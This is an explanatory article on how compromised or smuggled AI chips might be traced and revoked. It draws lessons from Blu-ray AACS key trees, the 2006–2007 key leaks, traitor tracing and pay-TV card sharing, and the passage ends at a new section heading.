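# Tracing and revoking compromised AI chips: lessons from broadcast encryption

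## What it means to revoke an AI chip

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Most of the accelerators in large data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia. Revoking a chip means withdrawing its ability to decrypt data, to pass as genuine, or to run. Film studios, broadcasters and phone makers have had to cut off devices after someone copied a secret out of one. For AI chips, revocation is still mostly a proposal. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, wrote in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that no widely deployed technology could stop an unauthorised holder from using an AI chip after export.

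### Why anyone would want to

The plainest reason to revoke a chip is theft. A stolen accelerator works as well for the thief as for its buyer, but a chip that needed a current licence would be less worth stealing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to smuggling, suggesting that a government could allow exports to a country from which chips are often smuggled onward if smuggled chips soon stopped working. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, though such estimates have to be extrapolated from the schemes that investigators caught.

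A chip can also be compromised without leaving its owner's building. Some accelerators carry a secret key that proves their identity, and someone who copies that key can make other hardware pass for the chip.

A *diverted* chip works as designed but is held by someone without authorisation, such as a smuggler with a new GPU. A *compromised* chip is one whose secret key someone has copied, or whose built-in check someone has defeated. This can happen to a chip that was never diverted, for example if an employee at a lawful American data centre copies a GPU's key. The difference matters because a diverted chip still runs its built-in checks, so rules enforced by the hardware still constrain it, but they may not constrain a compromised chip.

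The wider argument for putting rules into hardware is that data and algorithms are easy to copy, while one party can withhold a chip from another. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names three properties that make computing power a natural target for regulation: outsiders can detect it, because large training runs draw a lot of electricity; suppliers can exclude people from it; and anyone can measure it in arithmetic operations. The supply chain is also narrow, since TSMC dominates fabrication and Nvidia dominates design. O'Gara and colleagues add that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule confined to them would leave nearly all chips unaffected.

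CNAS also complains that neither the exporter nor the US Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds a chip after the sale, so current export controls fall on whole countries and catch many harmless buyers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that the bureau enforcing these controls is also very short of resources. A chip that could prove its location, or that stopped working for unauthorized users, might let officials permit more sales.

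There are serious objections. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore may run cloud services for an American company or belong to a cluster whose operator has ties to China. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a backdoor for government agencies, but worries about privacy and weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide use. O'Gara and colleagues treat it as a warning and also note that any body with the power to disable chips becomes a target for people who want to disable them.

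Chip security has mostly protected owners from outsiders, but here the attacker may be the owner, who can tamper with the chip unobserved. CNAS concedes that the protections in Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, do not hold against an adversary with physical access. Much of the other hardware needed does not exist yet. Ansari rated 20 proposed hardware mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative, and found that those most needed for treaties, including hardware enforcement, were the least mature. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), written from the chip designer's side, relays a similar judgement, that work on enforcement consists largely of policy proposals, with little that an engineer could build from. An earlier CNAS report, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to achieve adequate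 hardware security.

Location checks are closer to use. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, a bill on these checks, to the annual defence package. On the whole, the case for acting at the point of manufacture looks strong because so few firms are involved, but trusting a chip years later in an adversary's building depends on engineering that nobody has yet demonstrated.

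### Keys, signatures, certificates and licences

A cryptographic key is a long random number that a device uses in a calculation. In *symmetric* encryption, the receiver unscrambles a message with the same key the sender used to scramble it. This method is fast, but both the sender and the receiver hold the key, so a thief can steal it from either.

Public-key cryptography divides the work between two mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps the private key, $sk$, and publishes the public key, $pk$. To sign a message $m$, the owner computes

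$$s = \text{Sign}(sk, m).$$

Anyone can then compute $\text{Verify}(pk, m, s)$, which is true only if someone with $sk$ signed exactly that message. No one can sign messages with the public key, so a thief who copies it gains nothing.

A *certificate* is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name. For example, a manufacturer might sign a statement that a certain public key belongs to chip 1041. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer's public key can then trust the chip's key, even if they have never dealt with that chip.

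*Attestation* combines these pieces. The chip measures its own state, such as the firmware (low-level software) it has loaded, and signs the measurements with its private key. The verifier, who might be a cloud customer, the manufacturer or a regulator, checks the signature and decides whether to accept the chip. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip creates its own key pair, ideally inside a dedicated security module, and outsiders receive the public key before any measuring begins.

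With a *licence*, an outside authority signs a permission and the chip checks the signature, using a copy of the authority's public key that the manufacturer put in memory nobody can rewrite. If the permission is missing or used up, the chip slows down or stops.

Mechanisms like these are already in use. The iPhone uses them to block unauthorised applications, Google uses them to verify remotely that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres, and Intel has sold licences that unlock extra functions in some of its processors. However, most customers of these products have little reason to spend heavily on breaking the mechanisms.

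### What a break yields

The damage from breaking one chip depends on what that chip held. Three designs cover most of the proposals.

The first case is a chip that only checks licences. A regulator might sign a licence for chip 1041 with sequence number 8, good for a fixed number of clock cycles. The chip verifies the signature, confirms that the licence names its own device number and that 8 comes after the sequence number of the last licence it used, and unlocks. A meter then counts cycles until the allowance runs out. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the signature stops counterfeits, the sequence number stops the owner from reusing an old licence, and the device number stops one licence from serving many chips.

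Now suppose someone defeats the meter in chip 1041. That chip then runs without licences, but chip 1042, in the next slot, still needs one. The only key inside chip 1041 was a public one, so the break exposed no secret that would work on other chips, and the attacker has to start again on each one. This is the most contained failure of the three, with two exceptions. If the authority's *private* signing key leaks, whoever has it can license every chip. And if the weakness lies in software that all the chips share, repeating the attack may take almost no effort. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the designs so that a method that works on one chip works on only a fraction of the rest.

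A chip that has to prove its identity must hold a private key of its own, and that changes what a break is worth. Location checks show how. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal outruns light, a round trip of $t$ seconds puts the chip within

$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

of the server, where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds means at most 1,500 kilometres. What the server has located, however, is whatever hardware holds the key. If the owner copies the key into a machine that stays near the server, the machine answers correctly and the real chip can be anywhere. Hardware or software that uses a copied key in this way is a *clone*, and one copied key can supply any number of them.

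The harm from revoking a key depends on how many chips the manufacturer gave it to. With a *per-chip key*, which is unique to one chip, the verifier can reject the key and shut out the original chip and all its clones without affecting any others. If the manufacturer had put the same key into a thousand chips, rejecting it would also shut out 999 legitimate ones. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but it is unclear how well it would work across hundreds of thousands of chips or against someone trying to imitate a fingerprint.

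The worst case is a chip that receives a secret which other devices also use. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2002) describes the standard example, an encrypted film disc. A single content key, $K$, encrypts the film. The disc's header contains $K$ in encrypted form, and each player uses its own keys to recover it. Because every player recovers the same $K$, anyone who extracts it from one player can publish it, and others can then decrypt the film without $K$ showing which player it came from. $K$ is a *derived credential*, meaning a key, token or decrypted secret that someone obtained by using a device's key and can pass on without revealing that key.

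The weights of an AI model, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, could leak in the same way. Suppose a developer sends encrypted weights only to chips that pass attestation. A compromised chip passes and decrypts the weights, and its owner copies them. The developer can refuse to send that chip any later models, but the copied weights will run on any suitable hardware, and nothing done to the chip can recover them. This is *forward-only revocation*, which denies a device what the supplier issues afterwards but doesn't affect what the device already holds. Naor and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for discs. Their methods make leaked keys useless for future transmissions, but stopping pirates who redistribute content through their own channels requires other remedies.

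A real product could combine all of these. An accelerator might need a licence to run, hold an identity key for attestation, and use that identity to obtain a model. An attacker who defeated only the licence check would be able to run one machine without a licence, while one who extracted the identity key might also obtain the model's weights.

### Who carries out the revocation

A revocation has no effect until someone or something enforces it. The three possible enforcers differ in whether they can affect a chip that is already compromised.

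The chip can enforce the rule on itself. CNAS sketched a security module that would block the chip from operating unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence. This could be effective against a diverted chip, which would stop working once the smuggler could no longer get new licences for it. It may do nothing against a compromised chip, because someone has already defeated the module that would enforce the revocation.

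A remote verifier can reject every device that presents a key known to have leaked, without relying on the chip's cooperation. But it can deny only what it controls, such as a connection to a service or the delivery of a model, and the chip itself goes on computing. Claims for location checks are therefore modest. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher whom Tavenner interviewed, says they would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but he does not say they would stop a smuggled chip from working. The verifier can also be another chip. In one scheme that O'Gara and colleagues discuss, accelerators authenticate one another before they exchange data, so the intact chips in a cluster could shut out one whose identity an authority had revoked. This could matter a good deal for training large models, which takes many chips in close communication.

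The supplier of the next key is in the strongest position to revoke a device. If the supplier doesn't send a decoder the key for tomorrow's broadcast, tampering with the decoder won't produce it. The owner has to get the key, or the decrypted programme, from somebody else.

A supplier can withhold either a licence or a decryption key, but only the key is needed for the computation itself. A decoder cannot decrypt a film without the key, whatever state the decoder is in. An AI chip whose licence check no longer works can run without a licence, because multiplying matrices requires no further secret once the chip has a model and some data. The supplier therefore controls only what the owner of a broken chip still needs to receive, such as a newer model in encrypted form. This is the main reason to be careful about applying lessons from film discs to AI chips.

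Under *renewal*, a chip stops by default. The authority issues short licences, and a chip whose licence isn't renewed stops working without being sent an order. CNAS stresses that this kind of licensing does not imply a power to shut chips down at will. It also means that a chip the authority wants to stop keeps running until its current licence runs out. Renewal still relies on the chip to check its own licence.

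### Revoking a receiver that never answers

*Broadcast encryption* is the branch of cryptography that deals with revocation by the supplier. It is a way to send one message to many receivers so that only the non-revoked ones can read it, without hearing back from any of them. Amos Fiat and Moni Naor coined the term. Naor and colleagues define the requirement using $\mathcal{N}$, the set of all $N$ receivers, and $\mathcal{R}$, the subset of $r$ receivers to revoke. Every receiver outside $\mathcal{R}$ must be able to decrypt the message, and the receivers in $\mathcal{R}$ must be unable to, even if they all pool their secrets. Pooling matters because a pirate device may contain keys from several compromised players.

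Suppose four disc players, A, B, C and D, each hold a different key, and the studio learns that someone has copied C's. On its next disc, the studio encrypts the film with a new key $K$ and puts three encrypted copies of $K$ in the header, one each for A, B and D. C and its clones can't decrypt any of these copies, so they can't play the film. This revokes C without relying on it to carry out a command from the studio.

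The problem with this header is its size. With a million players and ten revoked, it would hold 999,990 encrypted keys. Naor and colleagues' better scheme arranges the players in a tree and gives each a few hundred keys. Its header needs at most $2r - 1$ encrypted keys for $r$ revoked players, or 19 in this example. The header therefore grows with the number of revoked players and hardly at all with the number of honest customers.

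The receivers in these broadcast encryption schemes are *stateless*, meaning that a player cannot record what it has seen before and must work from its original keys and the current disc. Each new disc therefore has to carry, in effect, the whole current list of revocations, and a revoked player can still read older discs. An AI chip could instead store a counter that only goes up, as the sequence numbers on licences require, and reject anything older. But some AI developers isolate their machines from outside networks to protect their models, and an isolated chip may be about as hard to reach as a disc player in a living room.

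### Four questions for any revocation

The operator of such a system has to find out whether the leaked key belongs to one chip, a production batch or the licensing authority, because that determines how many devices a revocation will affect. O'Gara and colleagues prefer a key that the chip generates itself, because a key created elsewhere and copied in has existed outside the chip, and its security depends on the deletion of the original.

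*Tracing* means working out which device a leaked key or credential came from. It is easy if the pirate publishes a per-chip key and the manufacturer has a register of public keys and owners. It is harder with a sealed pirate decoder, because the investigator can only send it test messages and see which ones it decrypts. Naor and colleagues give a procedure for this, but note that it may not identify every key inside the decoder. A content key or file of weights leaked on its own is even harder to trace, unless the distributor has marked each recipient's copy.

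A third question is what revocation will stop. It could mean refusing a chip's attestation, withholding the next decryption key, or halting the chip. Officials who want to halt a chip may only be able to refuse its attestation.

A *stranded chip* is a legitimate chip that stops being usable or trusted because of a revocation. This can happen because it shared a key with the compromised device or was behind a network barrier when its renewal came due. Even a low error rate can disrupt a large cluster. If a scheme wrongly cut off one chip in 10,000 each month, the operator of a 100,000-chip cluster would lose ten chips a month, and losing a single chip can stall a large training run.

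## Blu-ray and HD DVD: revoking players that never report back

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) encrypts Blu-ray discs and HD DVDs, a rival high-definition format that the industry has abandoned. Eight companies, including Disney, Sony, Intel and IBM, developed AACS around the tree scheme that Naor and colleagues first published in 2001. A licensing body, the AACS Licensing Administrator (AACS LA), issues the keys and decides which players to revoke.

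The encryption on ordinary DVDs could not single out one player. It had only 409 player keys, as Sui explains in *A Security Analysis of Some Physical Content Distribution Systems* (2008), and each manufacturer put its own subset of them into its players. A leaked subset therefore pointed to a manufacturer, and revoking it would have cut off every player that manufacturer had sold.

### From the player's keys to the film

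An AACS player decrypts a film through a chain of keys. It leaves the factory with a set of *device keys* and uses one of them to compute a *processing key*, which decrypts the *media key* in the disc's header. The player combines the media key with an identifying number on the disc, and the result decrypts the *title key*, which decrypts the film.

AACS LA revokes players at the step where a player uses a processing key to decrypt the media key. It encrypts the media key under a few processing keys and chooses them so that every player except the revoked ones can compute one of them.

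### One revoked player out of eight

Picture eight players at the bottom of a tree, numbered 8 to 15.

```
                 1
         2               3
     4       5       6       7
   8   9   10  11  12  13  14  15
```

Suppose someone has copied the keys of player 10. AACS LA needs a key that the other seven players can compute and player 10 cannot. For any node $i$ with a node $j$ below it, the scheme defines a group $S_{i,j}$, which contains every player under $i$ except those under $j$ (or $j$ itself, if $j$ is a player). Each group has its own key, $L_{i,j}$. Player 10 is the only player missing from $S_{1,10}$, so the header needs just one copy of the media key, encrypted under $L_{1,10}$. The scheme is called *subset difference* because each group is one set of players minus another.

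The clever part is how seven players come to know $L_{1,10}$ without storing it. AACS LA gives node 1 a random secret, its label, and feeds the label into a function $G$ that is easy to compute forwards and infeasible to reverse. The output has three parts: a label for the left child, a key for the node itself, and a label for the right child. The same step then produces labels and keys all the way down:

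$$G(\text{label}_{1,j}) = \text{label}_{1,2j} \;\Vert\; L_{1,j} \;\Vert\; \text{label}_{1,2j+1}$$

Anyone who has a node's label can compute the labels of all the nodes below it, but none above it. Each player receives the label of the sibling of each node on its path to the top, meaning the other node under the same parent. The path of player 10 runs through nodes 5, 2 and 1, so it receives the labels of nodes 11, 4 and 3, and cannot compute the label of node 10 from any of them. Player 11 receives the label of node 10 directly. Player 8 can compute it in one step from the label of node 5, and player 12 in two steps from the label of node 2. Every player can therefore compute the key used to shut out any other player, but not the key used to shut out itself.

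AACS LA repeats the labelling, with fresh secrets, for the smaller trees that start at nodes 2 to 7. Player 10 thus holds three labels for the whole tree, two for the tree under node 2 and one for the tree under node 5. One further key covers the case in which nobody is revoked, which makes seven. For $N$ players the count is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2^2 N + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 N + 1.$$

A player that stored the key of every group it belonged to would need 17 keys even in this small tree, and nearly $4N$ in a large one.

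When more than one player is revoked, the size of the header depends on where the revoked players are in the tree. Revoking players 10 and 11 takes one encrypted key, for $S_{1,5}$. Revoking 8 and 10 takes three: $S_{4,8}$ covers player 9, $S_{5,10}$ covers player 11, and $S_{1,2}$ covers the right half of the tree. Revoking $r$ players never takes more than $2r-1$ keys. The sets can be found by working upwards from the revoked players, joining two branches at a time. Each of the $r-1$ joins adds at most two keys, and whatever remains may need one more, so the total is at most $2(r-1)+1 = 2r-1$. In simulations by Naor and colleagues, revoking players at random positions took about $1.25r$ keys on average.

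### The cost for four million chips

Suppose a manufacturer had sold $2^{22}$ accelerators, about 4.2 million, and had to revoke 1,000 of them. The table compares subset difference with two simpler schemes, assuming 16-byte keys. The first sends every remaining chip its own encrypted copy. The second, also from Naor and colleagues, assigns an independent key to each node in the tree and gives each chip the keys on its path from the root.

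| Scheme | Keys stored in each chip | Encrypted keys in the header, at most | Size of those keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy per chip | 1 | 4,193,304 | 67 MB |
| One key per tree node | 23 | about 12,000 | 193 KB |
| Subset difference | 254 | 1,999 | 32 KB |

The 254 stored keys take up about 4 KB. The example is close to the real system. Sui reports that the AACS specification gives each player 253 device keys, which matches the formula for a tree of 22 levels without the extra key for the case of no revocations. The full AACS tree has 31 levels, enough for two billion players. The cryptographer Hal Finney explained in *Hal Finney on 'AACS and Processing Key'* (2007) that subset difference runs only in the lowest 22 levels. This creates 512 separate trees, and AACS LA seemed to be using one of them.

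The space set aside on a disc limits how many players can be revoked. DVD Audio, an earlier format, reserved 3 MB for its header. Naor and colleagues calculated that the scheme it used could revoke about 10,000 devices in that space, while subset difference could revoke up to 250,000. The older scheme could also lock out legitimate players. It gave each device a selection of shared keys, and as revocations used up those keys, there was a small but growing chance that a legitimate device would have no working keys left. Subset difference always excludes the revoked players and no others.

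These space-saving methods are unnecessary if the receiver can answer. A server in contact with each chip can store one key per chip, check the chip's number against a list of 1,000 revoked chips, and refuse to serve a listed chip or let its short-lived permission expire. Discs need the header because the factory makes one message for everybody and cannot refuse anyone later.

A short header would save little space even if a developer delivered an encrypted model on a drive to chips in an isolated data centre. The developer would presumably know which chips it was delivering to, and a separate encrypted key for each of 100,000 chips takes 1.6 MB. Even a header for all 4.2 million chips would take only 67 MB, while the weights of a large model can run to hundreds of gigabytes. The short header is the disc scheme's most admired feature, but AI chips probably need it less than any other part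 of the scheme.

The scheme also concentrates risk at the authority. Naor and colleagues point out that the authority can regenerate every node's label from one master secret instead of storing them all. But anyone who copied that secret could compute every player's keys, and no header could then exclude the thief without excluding everyone else. Naor and colleagues suggest dividing the authority's job among several servers so that there is no single point to attack.

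### Why old discs stay readable

Revoking a player affects only future discs, because AACS LA cannot change the header on a disc already pressed. If player 10 could read a 2006 disc when the disc was new, a clone of player 10 can still read it today.

Many communication systems have *forward secrecy*, which means that someone who steals a key today can't use it to read earlier messages. Receivers typically achieve this by replacing their keys at intervals and deleting the old ones. Sui considered adding forward secrecy to AACS and concluded that the existing methods don't suit AACS, because customers expect a player to open films from any year. The player's keys must therefore still open old discs, and anyone who copies those keys can open them too.

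AI chips may be freer than disc players to delete old keys. An accelerator that only ever runs the current model could delete the keys to earlier ones, so a thief who copied its secrets afterwards could not decrypt the earlier models. Deletion would not help if the chip was already compromised when it received those models.

Revocation takes time to work even on new discs. Content owners order the headers well before the discs reach the shops, according to *Unifying Broadcast Encryption and Traitor Tracing for Content Protection* (Jin and Lotspiech, 2009). A key that leaks in the meantime may open discs that are still unsold.

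### The leaks of 2006 and 2007

AACS reached the market in the spring of 2006. By Sui's account, from 27 December that year attackers could extract the title key of any film from WinDVD and PowerDVD, two software players for Windows. Anyone who had a disc and its title key could then copy the film. A title key belongs to a film rather than a player, so its publication gave AACS LA nothing to revoke.

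On 11 February 2007, attackers recovered two processing keys that together covered every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on sale. Copying a disc also required its identifying number, which was hard to read with ordinary equipment, but Finney notes that people had put databases of these numbers online.

Two keys could do so much damage because AACS LA had not yet revoked anyone. Finney explains that AACS LA treated one unused leaf of the tree as revoked from the start and encrypted the media key to everybody else. In the tree of eight, this is like revoking player 10 before anybody has built it. Every disc then uses $L_{1,10}$, which all seven real players can compute. If $L_{1,10}$ turns up on a website, it could have come from any of them.

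AACS LA knew which software to investigate only because the attackers made little effort to hide what they had used. On 24 February the attackers also extracted some of WinDVD's device keys. On 16 April, 64 days after the processing keys came out, AACS LA announced that it had revoked the software players' device keys. On 23 May someone posted a new processing key, which stayed valid for 107 days, until 7 September.

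Sui attributes this second delay to the time it takes to repair a player. If the manufacturer had only replaced the keys, the attackers could have extracted the new ones in the same way. Manufacturers were entitled to 90 days' notice before a revocation so that they could redesign the product first. This problem would be harder to solve for AI chips, because a weakness in silicon may last as long as the chip does, and revoking one copied key is of limited use while the owner of another chip can copy its key too.

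Finney reports the general belief that each hardware player had its own place in the tree, while all copies of a software player shared one. Revoking WinDVD's leaked keys would therefore have stopped every lawful copy of the old version from playing new discs until its owner installed an update. The designers could accept this because software is easy to replace. Chips can't be replaced by a download, so revoking a group of them in the same way could leave their owners locked out for much longer.

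Meanwhile SlySoft, a company in Antigua, was selling a program that could copy almost every high-definition film on the market. It used leaked keys that AACS LA had not revoked, and Sui, writing in 2008, thought AACS LA was probably still trying to identify them. If attackers can extract a new key faster than the authority can revoke the old one, revocation never catches up. Even if they need a few months to extract a key, a pirated copy still appears within a few months of the film's release.

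### Tracing with and without a pirate player

How much an investigator can learn from a leak depends on which secret comes out.

| What the pirate publishes | What it opens | What it reveals about the source |
|---|---|---|
| All of a player's device keys | Every disc whose header does not exclude that player | The exact place in the tree |
| A processing key | Every disc whose header uses that key | A group of players, which may be nearly all of them |
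| A title key or a decrypted film | One film | Nothing, unless different players receive different versions |

Jin and Lotspiech divide piracy into two attacks along these lines. In a *clone attack*, the pirate builds a device or program around extracted device keys, as SlySoft apparently did. In an *anonymous attack*, the pirate keeps the device keys private and gives out only a media key or the decrypted film. (Satellite television has the same problem with shared control words, the short-lived keys that unscramble a channel.)

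An investigator can test a clone by feeding it special headers, in which random numbers replace some of the encrypted media keys, and watching whether it still plays. Suppose that AACS LA has revoked player 10 and then buys a pirate program that contains the keys of player 11. The program plays discs made for $S_{1,10}$, so its keys could have come from any of seven players. AACS LA splits this group into $S_{1,2}$, which contains players 12 to 15, and $S_{2,10}$, which contains players 8, 9 and 11. The program stops playing when AACS LA replaces the encrypted media key for $S_{2,10}$ with a random number, so the source is one of those three. AACS LA then separates player 11 from players 8 and 9. Replacing the encrypted media key for player 11 stops the program, which identifies player 11 as the source.

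A real clone might work only some of the time or contain keys from several players. The general test therefore relies on probabilities. Take a header with $m$ entries, and let $p_j$ be the chance that the clone plays when the first $j$ entries are spoiled. With nothing spoiled the chance is $p_0 = p$, and with everything spoiled it is $p_m = 0$. Somewhere along the way, spoiling one more entry must lower the chance by at least the average step:

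$$p_{j-1} - p_j \ge \frac{p}{m}.$$

The clone must hold the key for that entry, so at least one of its sources belongs to that group. The investigator splits the group and starts again. The procedure ends when it finds a single player or produces a header that all legitimate players can read but the clone can't. Naor and colleagues accept either result because the clone stops working on new discs in both cases. They assume that the investigator can reset the clone after each test, so that it can't detect the testing and lock itself.

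The number of tests grows quickly when pirates pool their keys. Jin and Lotspiech put it at over 100 million for a clone with keys from 100 players. They say this would take 15 years at one minute per test, but 100 million minutes is about 190 years. They propose putting many different media keys in the same header, each of which leads to a slightly different version of the film. A test then has as many possible results as there are versions, instead of only "plays" and "does not play". In their simulations with 4 million players and 1,024 versions, finding all 100 sources took about 600 tests. They report that AACS adopted the design, but they invented it, and their paper is the only evidence here for the claim.

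An anonymous attack leaves no device to test, so the distributor has to make the copies differ before a leak. AACS discs can carry several variations of some scenes, each with its own watermark and key, and each player can decrypt only one variation of each scene. The watermarks in a pirated copy then show which variations the player decrypted.

Jin and Lotspiech give an example with a series of 255 films, each made in 256 versions. If AACS LA assigned the versions at random among 4.2 million players, one pirated film would leave about 16,000 suspects, two would leave 64, and four would almost always leave only the culprit. A group of pirates can mix their versions, and tracing them takes roughly as many films as the group has members, so the investigator must wait for more piracy before acting. The scheme that AACS originally used for this also became less effective over time, because pirates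 could combine revoked keys with keys that nobody had yet detected. The inventors estimated that it could handle about 40 traced players, compared with 10,000 for their new design.

An AI developer who wanted to trace stolen weights this way would likewise have to prepare a slightly different version for each customer before the first delivery.

A title key is short enough to post anonymously in a comment, whereas a film takes up many gigabytes. To make such leaks more cumbersome, Naor and colleagues suggest encrypting different parts of the content with different keys, so that a pirate has more to distribute. The header grows in proportion to the number of keys, which is another reason they wanted it to be short.

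### Releasing keys slowly

*Pirate Evolution* (Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu, 2007) showed that a pirate with keys from a few leaked players can produce many generations of clones by releasing the keys gradually. Each player can compute keys for many groups, large and small. A clone that contains only the key of a large group reveals very little to the investigator, and once AACS LA has split that group, the pirate can release a second clone with a key for one of the smaller parts. In a system with $N$ places for players, a pirate with the keys of $t$ players can produce up to $t \log_2 N$ generations of clones, as long as $t$ is no larger than $\log_2 N$. The paper took AACS to have $2^{31}$ places, so ten leaked players could supply up to 310 generations, each of which AACS LA would have to find, test and disable. This maximum assumes that the pirate compromises well-placed players and uses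 their keys in the best order. If AACS LA used only trees of 22 levels, as Finney describes, the same formula gives 220.

Jin and Lotspiech later proposed a defence that allows fewer generations but needs a longer header. Kiayias reviewed it in *On the Effects of Pirate Evolution on the Design of Digital Content Distribution Systems* (2011) and found that, given this attack, the simpler scheme with one key per tree node was often the better choice in practice. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu proved only the crudest scheme immune, in which every receiver has its own key and header entry. A pirate with ten such keys gets ten clones, because each key can belong to only one device. That header was too long for disc makers to use, but a developer shipping a model to AI chips could probably use it.

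## Pay television: renewed subscriptions and shared decryption keys

A satellite broadcaster has much the same problem as a disc maker because its receivers often can't send messages back. But the broadcaster transmits continuously, so it can keep changing its keys and withhold the new ones from anyone who has stopped paying. A copied key should then stop working quickly, in some cases within seconds. Pay television is therefore a fair test of whether key renewal is enough on its own.

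### From the subscriber's card to the picture

A subscriber typically has a set-top box and a smart card, a plastic card containing a small computer that stores a secret key. The broadcaster scrambles the video with an 8-byte key called a *control word*, which it usually replaces every 5 to 10 seconds, according to *A New Key Establishment Protocol and its Application in Pay-TV Systems* (Roelse, 2013). Roelse works for Irdeto, a company that supplies these systems.

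Two kinds of message travel alongside the video. An *entitlement management message* specifies what a card's owner may watch, and can renew or cancel that permission. An *entitlement control message* carries an encrypted control word and specifies which permission a card needs to use that word. In the sequence that *Java Card for PayTv Application* (2013) describes, the card first decrypts the management message with its individual key to obtain a service key. If the subscription covers the programme, the card uses the service key to decrypt each control word and passes it to the box, which unscrambles the next few seconds of video.

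$$\text{card's own key} \rightarrow \text{service key} \rightarrow \text{control word} \rightarrow \text{video}$$

Only the first of these keys is unique to one card. Roelse explains that the broadcaster lacks the bandwidth to send every card its own encrypted copy of every control word. With a million subscribers and a new 8-byte control word every ten seconds, that would take 6.4 megabits a second for a single channel, about as much as the video itself. The broadcaster can send each card an occasional message, but all cards have to share the same control words.

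Schoen (2025), in *encrypted broadcasts* on a cryptography mailing list, distinguished two ways to cancel a card. The broadcaster can order one receiver to stop, or it can change the shared key and send the new one separately to everyone else. The order works only if it reaches the card. Kuhn's *Attacks on Pay-TV* lists a pirate device that blocked deactivation messages for cards from BSkyB, a British broadcaster. Blocking messages doesn't help against a key change.

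### Disabling cards over the air

On Sunday, 21 January 2001, the US satellite company DirecTV made the best-known attempt to destroy pirate cards by broadcast. Its targets were "H" cards, which DirecTV had shipped with receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999 and which pirates had learned to reprogram to open every channel. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) reconstructs the attack, mostly from sources among the pirates.

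DirecTV could rewrite the software on its cards by satellite. At first it broadcast a program that searched for pirate code and damaged any card that contained it. The pirates responded by making their cards read-only. DirecTV then sent a few bytes of data to all H cards and reprogrammed the set-top boxes to reject any card that lacked them, so pirates had to add the bytes by hand or make their cards writable again. It repeated this until November 2000, making 63 updates in all. The pirates eventually realised that the bytes from these updates formed a program, and predicted correctly that it would let DirecTV disable their cards on command. DirecTV later sent the command, which wrote an endless loop into a write-once part of the card's memory.

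Nobody published a reliable count of the disabled cards. The Register wrote of thousands. Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* quotes a Wired article that put the number in the tens of thousands, and an unsourced estimate of 100,000 cards and 98% of the pirates' capacity to steal the signal. Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* cites a pirate website's claim that 75 to 80% of hacked cards were hit. DirecTV called it "by far our most successful effort" but declined to explain what it had done. None of these accounts mentions honest subscribers losing their cards, but none examined whether any did.

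The effect did not last. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* reported that websites were soon full of advertisements for repairs, which used a personal computer to keep the satellite signal from reaching the damaged card. One pirate webmaster expected this to work for as long as DirecTV served H cards. The Register reported that hacked versions of the next generation of cards were already on sale.

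DirecTV could push 63 updates onto cards held by hostile owners because those owners wanted to watch television, and a second device, the set-top box, rejected any card that lacked the latest updates. The owner of an isolated AI chip, however, could refuse updates for as long as the chip needed nothing from outside.

### One paying customer, many viewers

Pirates could also share a subscription without reprogramming a card. In *control-word sharing*, also called card sharing, a paying subscriber connects a card to the internet and forwards each control word to other people's receivers as the card produces it. Those receivers pick up the same scrambled broadcast, so they need only the control word to unscramble it.

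*Towards a Replacement for the DVB Common Scrambling Algorithm* (2009), by the television consultancy Farncombe, explains that when European broadcasters agreed on a common scrambling method in the 1990s, they believed it didn't matter much if somebody intercepted a control word, because it would expire before anyone could use it in another box. Home broadband made it possible to share control words before they expired. Sending a 64-bit control word every ten seconds takes 6.4 bits per second, so a server could supply 100,000 receivers with about 640 kilobits per second, ignoring network overhead, which is less than one video stream. Farncombe found a site that offered European channels this way from £20 a month, though it had not verified the site's claims.

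Renewal doesn't stop this sharing. The source card belongs to a customer who pays on time, so the broadcaster renews it every month. Nobody has copied its key or defeated its checks. The control word is a derived credential that is identical for every subscriber, so it can't be traced to the device it came from, just as a published title key from a Blu-ray disc can't. If it expired sooner, the pirate's server would only have to send more messages.

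The broadcaster's own records may show nothing unusual. heise online's *BGH bombshell on card sharing* describes a Bavarian case in which the defendants had run a professional sharing network for years. A lower court put the damage at more than €1.4 million, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the sharing was not computer fraud. According to a summary in the criminal-law journal HRRS, the court reasoned partly that the broadcaster sends its encrypted signal to every receiver anyway, so the extra viewers cost it nothing.

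Renewal limits how long a credential is useful. Only binding it to one device, or making it differ between devices, limits who can use it. A short-lived access token for an AI service would have the same weakness if any machine could present it, since a lawful chip could fetch a new token every few seconds and pass it on. (A licence that answers a random number from one particular chip avoids this.)

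### Binding control words to one receiver

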